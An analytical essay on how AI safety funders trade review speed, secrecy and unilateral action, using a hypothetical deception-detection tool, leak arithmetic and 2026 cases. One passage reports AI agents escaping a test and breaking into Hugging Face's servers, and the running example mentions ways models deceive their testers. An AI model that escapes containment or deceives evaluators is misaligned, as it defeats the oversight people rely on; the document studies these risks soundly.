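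A commenter, David T, asked how much these funders use part-time external reviewers, the usual way to relieve such a bottleneck in other fields. He thought truly independent AI specialists might be hard to find. The Long-Term Future Fund relied largely on part-timers, and its *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* defends the choice. The fund's outgoing head argues that full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep views about a subject because they spend so little time doing the work they fund. He doubts that "evaluator hours" are the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well, and cares more about noticing important ideas that others have overlooked. He accepts that dedicated staff are better at handling many small grants.

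A commenter called Buhl made the most direct challenge, asking why Coefficient Giving didn't lower its standard of rigour instead of hiring. Hazell replied in June that AI safety funders already seemed to be investigating grants less rigorously than a year before, which he called a subjective impression. He did not say whether the grants had got worse.

Suppose a fund has 200 hours of reviewers' time, a hundred proposals like the deception tool, and enough money for all of them. A full investigation takes 20 hours and is right 80% of the time, while a two-hour read is right 70% of the time.

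| How the fund uses its 200 hours | Total value in points |
|---|---|
| Investigates ten fully and leaves the rest in the queue | 470 |
| Funds all hundred unread | 2,500 |
| Investigates ten fully and funds the rest unread | 2,720 |
| Reads all hundred for two hours each | 3,550 |

The most rigorous policy does worst by a wide margin because ninety applicants get no answer. Buhl's suggestion looks very good here, but its value depends on how much a reader can learn in two hours. If the short read is right only 60% of the time, it adds nothing, and the fund should investigate ten proposals and fund the rest. If half the proposals are also harmful, funding them unread loses money on average, and the slow, rigorous policy becomes the best of the four.

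Nobody in the thread offered figures on how accuracy improves with time. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, experts who spent about nine minutes on each pair of research ideas did no better than chance, so very short reviews may be worth little. We don't know how much better they would have done with two hours.

Lowering the standard also leaves the legal and administrative work in place. A commenter, Jay K, pointed out that a funder's legal risk and operating costs rise roughly with the number of grants, whatever their size, so a hundred small grants need far more administration than ten large ones. The Long-Term Future Fund's experience fits this. Some of the grants its outgoing head was most excited about went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to policy, and many of these took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risk for the fund's parent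 organisation.

### Faster ways to fund

A quick decision can matter more than a careful one if the applicant has other options. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major AI lab and started an organisation with seed funding from Coefficient Giving. Both had other job offers, and she thinks the funder would probably have lost them if it had moved more slowly.

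The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offers speculation grants, which one person can approve alone. According to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, the grants began in 2022 with about 20 volunteers and $4 million. The approvers now have about $20 million between them, and most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. Applicants must still submit a full application for the slower panel round, and SFF subtracts the speculation grant from anything the panel awards.

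The Survival and Flourishing Fund illustrates how it adjusts approvers' budgets with the example of Alice, an approver who can direct $200,000. She recommends a $50,000 grant, leaving her $150,000. The panel later values the grant at $33,000, on a scale where the best dollar in the round counts as a full dollar. If the main funder has decided to pay three times the panel's valuation, Alice's budget rises by $99,000, to $249,000. This gives her more influence over future grants, though she never receives any of the money herself.

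A commenter on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's forum announcement saw a problem with these incentives. If the panel can't value a grant below zero, Alice loses no more by funding something harmful than by funding something useless. She may then take a gamble that is bad on average but would make hers the highest-valued grant of the round if it succeeded.

If a success adds $99,000 to Alice's budget and a failure adds nothing, spending $50,000 increases her budget on average whenever success is more than about 51% likely. But with the deception tool's stakes, funding is worthwhile only if success is more than 60% likely. If a harmful tool would lose 1,000 points instead of 150, that threshold would rise to 91%, while Alice's would stay at 51%. SFF doesn't specify in its published rules whether a valuation can be negative. It chooses approvers it trusts, and those who care more about results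 than about their budgets won't be tempted to fund tools that aren't worth the risk. Still, a penalty for harmful grants would be an easy improvement.

The panel is also short of time, which makes it a weak check on the people who approve grants alone. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a round with more than 200 applications, in which SFF expected each panel member to work for 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent longer, sometimes several times as long in past rounds, and still felt "starved for time". He thought the process was "clearly breaking down", although AI tools had helped.

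Lightcone Commons, a platform that launched in 2026, tries to save reviewers' time by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their field. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, suggests that funders set aside about 10 hours if they only want to choose which evaluators to trust, and about 50 if they want to pick the grants themselves. The platform pays evaluators 2% of the money they direct, so they earn nothing by persuading a funder to hold money back.

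Funders on the platform can give chosen people budgets to spend immediately on urgent projects. If the next round awards a project money, that money first refills the budget. The person who made the early grant therefore bears the risk that nobody else will want to fund the project. Funders can check each of these payments themselves, have staff go through a short checklist, or let them go out without review. This lets funders match the level of review to the risk, although someone still has to recognise which grants are risky.

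Manifund runs a regranting programme, which gives experts budgets to grant as they see fit. *Where regrantors give*, published by Manifund, records 331 grants totalling $5.1 million by mid-2026, or about $15,000 each. Manifund can pay within days of a recommendation. Some schemes connected with it make even smaller grants. According to Manifund, Leo Gao launched a microgrant programme on the day he first shared his plan for it, and soon made ten grants of $10,000 each. At $3,300 an hour, three hours of review would cost almost as much as one of those grants.

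Small grants limit the money a mistake can waste, but not the harm it can do. Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, reviewed some of Manifund's earlier choices, including a $200,000 grant, recommended by a single regrantor, for a confidential AI benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. He worried that new benchmarks help developers train more capable models, and he couldn't tell whether this one would because the proposal was confidential. The review ends with some warning signs: a large sum, an established recipient, and only one regrantor, who is extremely busy. A fund could check for these in a minute and slow down only the grants that have several of them.

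The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team and will mostly make grants below $150,000. EA Funds, which runs it, says a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot can go ahead. It expects most grants to achieve little and a few large successes to make up for the rest. It plans to limit mistakes by keeping grants small and publishing what it funds and why, so that donors can judge the results.

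The new fund started with about $1 million. Two full-time staff would together have about 3,600 working hours a year, or one hour for every $280 in the fund. The figure for a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving is 60 times as high. Money therefore limits the fund far more than time does, and it can spend a day on a $25,000 proposal as long as the applicant can wait. If it raises much more money without hiring, it should review each proposal more quickly. The fund has not yet promised any response times.

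### Evidence on results

No published study seems to compare the outcomes of AI safety grants made quickly with those of grants made slowly. Funders do have examples, and Manifund has quantified one. In *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), it calculates the return on its early support for the research group Timaeus as if Timaeus had been a start-up. Timaeus raised about $600,000 in 2023. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million that went in 2026 to the merged organisation it is now part of. That share is $32 million, a 53-fold return. On this measure, Manifund's $143,000 is now worth $7.6 million, more than Manifund has spent on all its regranting.

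This measures how much money later funders were willing to give, which is at best an indirect sign of whether the research made AI safer. The 20% is a guess, though Manifund calls it conservative. A bigger problem is that Timaeus might have existed anyway. Richardson thinks the group would probably have found its other funding without Manifund, and credits the early grants with helping it start several months sooner. If so, Manifund should count only the value of those months. They could still be worth a lot for $143,000, but much less than the whole organisation.

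Some grants have failed too, but nobody seems to have counted them. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted grants for advocacy that caused a political backlash, or for poor research that discredited a promising approach. It's not clear how long anyone had investigated those grants, so they don't show that faster review would produce more grants like them. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can declines to rely on its evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund when judging the successor, since the team and scope are new. EA Funds promised a first report on the new fund before the end of 2026, but that will be far too early to show whether the grants worked.

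SFF's panel rates grants that individuals have already approved, and SFF could publish those ratings now. They would show how often a quick decision by one person matches a slower decision by a group, though both could be wrong. To find out which decisions were right, a funder could randomly assign proposals to a two-hour or a 20-hour review and track how the projects turned out. It would have to fund some projects that the reviewers rejected, to learn how often they were wrong to reject a project. Distinguishing 70% accuracy from 80% would take about 290 proposals in each group, by the usual statistical standards. At the Long-Term Future Fund's average pace, that is more than six years of grants, so several funders would probably have to run the experiment together.

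## The risk of circulating a sensitive plan

Each extra reviewer adds to the risk that a plan leaks before the applicant is ready to share it. For most proposals this hardly matters, because the applicant intends to publish the work anyway.

The researcher will release the deception tool if the fund pays for it, so a reviewer who talks about it early gives little away. The worst case is a reviewer who has a copy of a harmful tool, flags it, and then leaks it. There is a 24% chance that the tool is harmful and the reviewer flags it. If the reviewer then has a 2% chance of leaking it, the expected loss is 0.24 × 0.02 × 150, or about 0.7 points.

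Suppose the proposal has an appendix describing ways a model could deceive its testers without the tool detecting it. Reading the appendix would help a reviewer judge the tool, but it could also help someone who wanted a dishonest model to pass its tests.

### Danger, opposition and embarrassment

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. So can a general idea, or just evidence that something is possible, since a capable team can then work out the details. Even pointing to published material can help an attacker who doesn't know where to start. So the appendix may still be unsafe if the officer deletes the worked examples but leaves the general trick.

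Funders also call a plan sensitive when opponents could prepare for it, or when it would make its authors look bad. Bostrom's definition covers both cases, and his types include "enemy hazard" and "embarrassment hazard". For vetting, the term is more useful if it is kept for knowledge that endangers other people, because the losses are so different. Dangerous knowledge can hurt people who had no part in the plan, and nobody can take it back. A warning to opponents mainly hurts the plan, and it stops mattering once the plan is public. Embarrassment, which may be deserved, falls mostly on the authors.

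Fear of opponents is usually a weak reason not to consult anyone. Even if opponents who hear of a review can cut a working tool's gain by 40 points, the expected loss from a 2% chance of their hearing is only 0.02 × 0.56 × 40, or about 0.4 points. A good reviewer adds 22.

Fear of embarrassment is a better reason for keeping the reviewers' comments private than for hiding the plan. Bostrom cites a study that found evidence that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings. The quality of debate also seemed to fall. Reviewers may likewise hold back their doubts if they expect them to be published.

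### How the risk grows with each reader

Suppose each reader has a probability p of leaking the plan, and one reader's leak makes another's no more likely. The probability that at least one of n readers leaks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 2%, that gives 9.6% for five readers and 33% for twenty.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, used the same arithmetic to justify its secrecy rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74%. That chance falls to 21% at 95% each, and to 4% at 90%. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company will leak. The 95% and 90% cases support that conclusion, but at 99% the secrets would probably stay safe.

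To decide how many people should see the appendix, the officer can set the expected loss from a leak against what the readers add. With reviewers who are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, one adds 22 points, three add 33 and five add 38. This table subtracts the expected loss from a leak, at 2% per reader:

| Loss if the appendix leaks | One reader | Three readers | Five readers |
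|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| 200 points | 18 | 21 | 19 |
| 500 points | 12 | 4 | −10 |
| 1,500 points | −8 | −55 | −106 |

Five readers are better than three if a leak would lose less than about 140 points. Three are better than one up to about 280 points, and one is better than none up to 1,100. These limits depend heavily on the 2% risk that each reader leaks the plan, which is a guess. If the risk is 0.5%, one reader is better than none up to 4,400 points.

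Assuming that readers leak independently can overstate or understate the risk. If twenty readers use one shared document and the only danger is a 2% chance that the link gets out, the total risk is 2%, not 33%. But if each of the twenty shows the plan to an assistant who is just as likely to leak it, the risk rises from 33% to 55%. People may also talk more freely when too many others know the plan for a leak to be traced.

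The risk of a leak also grows with time. If each reader has a 2% chance of leaking the plan during a two-month review, five readers have a 26% chance of at least one leak over six months. A slow review therefore reduces a sensitive plan's value both by delaying it and by giving it more time to leak.

### Ways to show people less

Before restricting anything, the officer should check that secrecy would achieve something. Summaries of writing on information hazards compiled by Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, suggest asking how large an effect the information could have and how "counterfactually rare" it is, meaning how few other people know it already or soon will. If any competent tester would think of the tricks in the appendix, hiding them from reviewers protects very little. Experts can misjudge this, though, because they tend to assume that what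 is obvious to them is widely known.

If the appendix is powerful and rare, she can remove it before sending the proposal to reviewers, though they will then judge the tool less accurately. Suppose a leak would lose 500 points. A reviewer who sees everything is worth 12 points after allowing for leaks, and one who sees only the safe part is worth more if their accuracy stays above about 71%. The redacted version can also go to more reviewers. Three who are each right 75% of the time are together worth 27 points, assuming the redacted text is safe.

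Redaction works badly when the flaw is in the redacted part. A reviewer can't notice that a trick defeats the proposed tool completely if the description of that trick has been removed. Visible gaps can also draw attention. Bostrom points out that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. It is therefore safer to put the sensitive details in a separate appendix and send out a proposal that makes sense without it than to send one with several pages blacked out.

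A trusted intermediary can fill some of the gap by reading the whole proposal and answering the reviewers' questions. The intermediary might confirm, for example, that the tool caught nine of the ten tricks without saying what they were. This exposes the appendix to one reader instead of five, but a mistake by that reader misleads everyone else. METR played this role in its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, and outsiders had to take much of the result on trust.

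Conjecture's policy, from July 2022, shows what a permanent system might look like. It sorts every project into one of three tiers:

- **Secret:** only people on a written list may know about the project.
- **Private:** the project is open to stated groups, such as the staff of another organisation.
- **Public:** anyone may hear about it, though staff should still use discretion.

An appointed coordinator, initially chief executive Connor Leahy, has access to all secret and private projects and settles doubtful cases. The policy covers knowledge that could speed up the development of very capable AI. It explicitly excludes public relations and reputational risks, so staff can't use it to hide something merely because it looks bad.

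Conjecture's policy favours secrecy. Anyone can ask for a new project to start as secret, and the coordinator has to justify refusing. Moving a project from secret to private requires the agreement of everyone on it. Making it public also requires approval from a strong majority of trusted outsiders, whom Conjecture was still choosing when it published the policy. Giving every member a veto will block many releases that would have done no harm. The veto is easier to defend here than it would be for an ordinary grant, because nobody can reverse a release.

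Conjecture also told staff to share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible. This leaves less for a thief to copy, but it makes review harder because an outside expert can't check a past conversation. Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter and, after some months, to write better guidance on which tier a project belongs in. Records of those quarterly reviews would help other organisations by showing whether projects ever moved out of the secret tier.

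*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a US-wide system for reporting things an AI model can do that are useful for both attack and defence, such as finding security holes in software. Whoever finds such a capability would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to "defenders", mainly government agencies and companies that can do something about the danger, and the public would be told later. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers commonly tell a software company about a flaw and wait for a fix before publishing.

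The delay is worthwhile only if defenders use it. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a developer that discovers, before release, that its model is good at cyberattacks. The developer and the government then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. O'Brien and colleagues also see a risk that companies worried about liability will report everything and overwhelm the coordinator with reports. Many of the experts they interviewed thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague.

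The proposal aimed to build on reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's SB 53 brings back part of the idea by requiring incident reports, but only after something has gone wrong. In December 2026, two companies followed nearly the full sequence without any special law.

### Encryption flaws with no names

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had made these discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings.

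This is an information hazard in the narrow sense, because an attacker who knew the methods might read other people's messages or forge their signatures. It is also a good case for partial disclosure, because a bank can start on the remedy without knowing which of its current algorithms is weak. The remedy is to move to newer standards, which rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. The companies said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

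A bank does need to know how urgent the move is, and the first announcements were confusing on this point. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the week before the joint statement. On Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers, but independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) called for organizations to speed up encryption upgrades immediately, citing private disclosures by AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

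The NSA's notice had called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two messages. Both can be true, since a significant threat need not be immediate. But people who didn't know the details couldn't tell whether they were, and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. The joint statement and a matching one from the director of national intelligence were an attempt to calm things down.

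The private consultation seems to have protected the methods so far, but the first announcement was unclear. The government and the companies could have shown the wording to a few outside cryptographers and bank security officers and asked what they concluded from it, without revealing anything about the methods.

When a company announces that weaknesses exist, researchers in other countries also learn that the search is worth their time. The companies argue that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this work, and that finding flaws early gives defenders time to act. The separate discoveries support this argument, because if two companies each found weaknesses within months, a third team probably can too. Complete silence might therefore have gained little time while leaving everyone else on the old algorithms.

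### A confidential bill that leaked

Two months earlier, on 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The leak led to a much wider review than the company had asked for. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court. The bill would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

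Critics quickly found specific faults. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, pointed out that the draft didn't require evaluators to be licensed. He expected them to compete for AI companies' business by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

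Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the weekend's criticism in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the company had published the ideas months before, lawmakers had wanted to see them as a bill, and Anthropic had shared the text with only a small number of congressional offices. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws to make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He offered to discuss the power to block models and the damage thresholds further, and noted that the thresholds came from California law.

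Mowshowitz thought these were minor fixes to a fundamentally flawed draft. In his view, a bill that a company circulates becomes the starting point for negotiation, so a weak one does damage even if it never passes. On the other hand, legislators and companies need to try out compromises that neither would defend in public, and if a draft might leak, people will write it with press coverage in mind.

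Nothing in the bill would have helped anyone build a weapon, so the leak threatened only Anthropic's negotiating position and its reputation. With so little to lose from a leak, showing the plan to more readers was the better choice by the officer's table. A lawyer who knew the subject could have made Bullock's objection to unlicensed evaluators without any confidential information, so a few such readers in September could have raised it privately. Anthropic may not have used all the readers it already had. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Dario Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its intended task.

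### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers depend on insiders who are willing to share information with them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the company and the researchers disagree about why.

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) collects the first reports, in which OpenAI said its investigation had found that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October the company said they had violated clear policies and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information the researchers had shared.

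ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

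Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules said. The researchers may have broken a reasonable confidentiality rule while trying to make AI safer, or the company may have used a reasonable rule to remove people it found inconvenient. In either case, the researchers and their managers may have understood the policy differently.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the researchers feared that the company's communications about them had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, outside reviewers will learn less. Suppose an evaluator's accuracy falls from 80% to 70% because staff now answer only the questions they have to. With the deception tool's stakes, the value of the review falls from 22 points to 10.5, even though the evaluator has the same formal access.

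The access documents in Conjecture's policy could prevent some of these disputes. Each secret project has one, which lists who may know about the project and which facts they may share more widely. Before inviting an evaluator in, a company could write a similar list, name someone who can approve additions within a day, and tell staff that anything on the list is safe to discuss. This would make bad faith easier to recognise, though it wouldn't prevent it.

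### What secrecy costs

The formula for leaks also gives the chance that at least one reader finds an error. Suppose the deception tool's 30% chance of harm comes from a single flaw, and each reader has a 10% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one reader notices it is 41% with five readers and 96% with thirty. If finding the flaw saves 150 points, the first reader is worth 0.3 × 0.1 × 150 = 4.5 points, and each later reader is worth 10% less than the one before.

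With a 2% chance of a leak per reader, and leaving aside the readers' time, the officer should keep adding readers until the next one risks more than they are likely to save:

| Loss from a leak | Best number of readers |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 29 |
| 100 points | 10 |
| 200 points | 2 |
| 225 points or more | None |

A fund that treats every embarrassing plan as dangerous will show such a plan to two people when it should show it to dozens. Those readers will probably be close colleagues, who tend to miss the same things.

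Secrecy also has slower effects. Nonlinear summarises an essay arguing that secret projects lose outside experts who would have pointed out their flaws. Disputes within these projects are then more likely to be decided by pleasing the right people than by technical merit, and leaders have less reason to make decisions they could defend in public. These losses build up gradually while the benefits of secrecy are easy to see, so organisations tend to keep secrets for too long. The essay recommends secrecy only as a rare, short-term measure.

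Corey Wood, who compiled the summaries, noticed that the essay gives no examples, and that private companies keep their product plans secret without obviously failing. Florian Dorner, who added comments, suggested that companies can tell from their profits when they are going wrong. By that reasoning, secrecy should be more harmful to an AI safety fund than to a phone manufacturer. A fund may wait years to find out whether a project helped, and until then most of the feedback it gets is other people's criticism.

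Trying to suppress information can also spread it. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former intelligence officer, it became a bestseller. Such cases are poor evidence that suppression usually fails, because we never hear about the secrets that people kept. Wood thinks suppression is unlikely to backfire in this way when an organisation controls the information from the start, because nobody sees it being taken away.

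The strongest reason for caution is that the officer can always show a plan to more people later, but she can't make anyone forget it. This supports starting with a small circle, just as it is often better to wait before taking an irreversible action, but it doesn't support keeping the circle small. Her first reader should be someone who can judge how dangerous the appendix is, because that judgment determines how many others can see it. If the reader says that most testers already know the tricks, the officer can send the full proposal to everyone else the same afternoon.

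She should also decide when the secrecy will end. The tricks in the appendix will stop being dangerous once developers have fixed their tests, and she can write that condition into the confidentiality agreement. Reviewers who know they can discuss the plan in six months may find it easier to keep quiet until then, and other researchers will eventually be able to look for what the reviewers missed.

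## Acting alone when others disagree

An officer who shows a plan to very few people may never find out that other funders have already turned it down. The researcher behind the deception tool can apply to several funds and needs only one to agree. If the tool is harmful and only one fund approves it, that fund has misjudged it.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) named a problem that arises when any one of several well-meaning people can take an action without the others' agreement. The person most optimistic about the action then decides for everyone, so harmful actions happen too often, even if most people judge correctly. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia, thinking a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large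 areas of farmland.

Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an item usually wins it and so tends to pay too much. But that bidder loses only their own money, while a funder who is too optimistic about the deception tool harms everyone who relies on safe models.

### How the risk grows with the number of actors

The model in Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the published version of the paper, has N actors who all want what is best for everyone. An action has a true value V, which none of them knows. Each actor's estimate equals V plus a random error, and each acts if their own estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is below x. If V is negative, an actor wrongly approves when the error is larger than −V, which has probability

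p = 1 − F(−V).

If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the N actors wrongly approves is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Then F(1) is 0.84, and a single actor has a 16% chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 29% with two actors, about 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten, even though each actor is as careful as before. Although a larger group's average estimate is more reliable, its highest estimate tends to be more inflated, and the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts.

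Among harmful plans, mildly harmful ones are the most likely to go ahead. With five actors, a plan worth −0.5 goes ahead 84% of the time and a plan worth −2 only 11% of the time. Shared errors make a panel of reviewers less useful, but they also reduce the risk that one of several actors will go ahead with a harmful plan. Five funds that always make the same mistakes are no more likely to fund a harmful tool than one fund is.

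An applicant who can try five funds, each with one independent reviewer who is right 80% of the time, is in the same position as an officer who keeps asking reviewers until one approves. The chance that a harmful tool gets funded is again 67%, and the expected value is 40 points instead of 47.

### What it means that nobody else has acted

When other people could have carried out a plan and didn't, their inaction is evidence against it. That evidence can make it worth reviewing a plan that otherwise looks safe enough to fund immediately.

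Suppose the officer thinks the tool has only a 10% chance of doing harm, too low for a reviewer who is right 80% of the time to change her mind. Then she hears that other funds have judged the tool on its merits and turned it down. If each was right 80% of the time and they judged independently, every refusal multiplies the odds of harm by four:

| Other funds that turned it down | Chance of harm | Funding at once | Value of a review |
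|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 75 | 0 |
| One | 31% | 23 | 23 |
| Two | 64% | −60 | 10 |
| Three | 88% | −119 | 0 |

After three refusals, she should drop the plan unless she can find a much better reviewer than the other funds had.

Often she will know only that nobody has funded the tool, which is weaker evidence because some funds may never have seen it. If each of five other funds had an even chance of seeing it, each fund that didn't fund it multiplies the odds of harm by 1.5. All five together raise the chance of harm from 10% to 46%, and a review is then worth about 30 points.

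She can learn more by asking the other funds whether they saw the proposal and why they said no. If a fund said no because it had run out of money, its refusal isn't evidence about the tool. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, recommends a similar check for anyone with a new idea, who should ask whether others have probably thought of it already and, if so, why nobody has acted on it. The essay adds that people tend to overrate their own ideas, which makes the check more useful for an applicant than for a funder.

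### Sharing, waiting and voting

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which asks people in this position to become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They suggest several ways to do it. This table compares some of them for five actors whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, and adds a rule of unanimity:

| How the five decide | Action worth −1 goes ahead | Action worth +1 goes ahead |
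|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| One named person decides | 16% | 84% |
| A majority vote decides | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All five must approve | 0.01% | 42% |

Pooling everyone's information gives the best results, but the actors may not know who the others are, and people who have heard all the same arguments often still disagree. If the plan is to publish something dangerous, explaining it to everyone who might have a view could cause the harm the actors are trying to avoid.

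Actors who can't talk to each other can each require a higher estimate of a plan's value before acting. Each should reason that their decision matters only if everyone else has declined, and ask what the plan would be worth in that case. In the paper's model, good and bad plans are equally common, and their values are typically about as large as the errors in estimating them. A lone actor should then go ahead on any estimate above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors, 1 with four and 1.13 with five. With five actors, the higher threshold stops most of the harmful plans and few of the good ones, since a good plan still needs only one of the five to support it. But it works this well only if all five adopt it. If one actor becomes more cautious and the other four carry on as before, a plan worth −1 still has at least a 50% chance of going ahead.

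The curse is partly a problem of bad reasoning, because perfectly rational actors would allow for it without being told. A note in the 2013 working paper describes actors who each see a green or red light that is right 75% of the time, and who may do best by acting on a green light only some of the time. If there are fifteen actors, good and bad actions are equally likely, and mistakes in either direction are equally serious, each should act on a green light about 15% of the time. A harmful action then goes ahead 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone acts on every green light.

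That is a large improvement, but they also miss 18% of the good actions. Averaged over good and harmful actions, they are wrong 30% of the time, compared with 25% for a single actor who decided for everyone and less than 2% for a majority vote. So even very clever actors have good reason to talk to each other.

People can also keep their own opinion and let the group decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might vote, follow an existing law or custom, or set up a new procedure. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. Someone who can't organise a vote can imagine one and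 act only if they think a majority would approve.

None of these remedies requires an authority over the whole field. *Digital minds advocacy* describes ten organisations each deciding whether to make AI welfare a national political issue when it would be better to wait. If each has a 90% chance of judging this correctly, the chance that all ten wait is only 35%. If critics inside and outside each organisation attack its reasoning, and this cuts its error rate from 10% to 3%, the chance rises to 74%. A simpler rule, that no organisation starts until a second one independently agrees, would also give 74%. The essay also suggests bargaining. An organisation that wants to start a protest movement and one that wants to lobby Congress might both give up their plans if they think doing both at once would be worse than doing neither.

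### Whether people hold back

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested how people behave when any member of a group can impose a decision on the rest. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. Everyone who could impose the decision shared a goal but had different information about whether the decision would help.

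People usually acted too readily. Many imposed an outcome that looked only slightly better than the alternative on their own information, although others might know more. But people also didn't want to be solely responsible if things went badly. This fear of blame reduced rash decisions when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, but in most situations it wasn't strong enough to offset their readiness to act.

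One of the games shows how the mistake grows with the group. A prize is in box A or box B, with equal probability. The group opens A unless at least one member chooses B. Each member gets a private hint that points to one of the boxes, along with the chance that the hint is right, from 51% to 100%. Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, a simulation of this game written for a course at the Santa Fe Institute, uses formulas fitted to the experimental data:

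| Size of group | Reliability at which people choose B | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 10 | 76% | 90% |
| 50 | 77% | 97% |

On average, people in groups of three were about as careful as they should have been. People in larger groups behaved almost the same, although they needed to be much more careful. Raising the prize from one cent to a dollar added about four percentage points to their threshold. These figures are a student's approximations. Individuals also varied widely around the averages, which matters because the least cautious member decides for the group.

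Answers to hypothetical scenarios may not match what policymakers or AI researchers would do with their careers at stake. Still, the results suggest that a small group of officers who know each other may already be careful enough, while a field with fifty independent funders would need an explicit rule.

### The horsepox experiment

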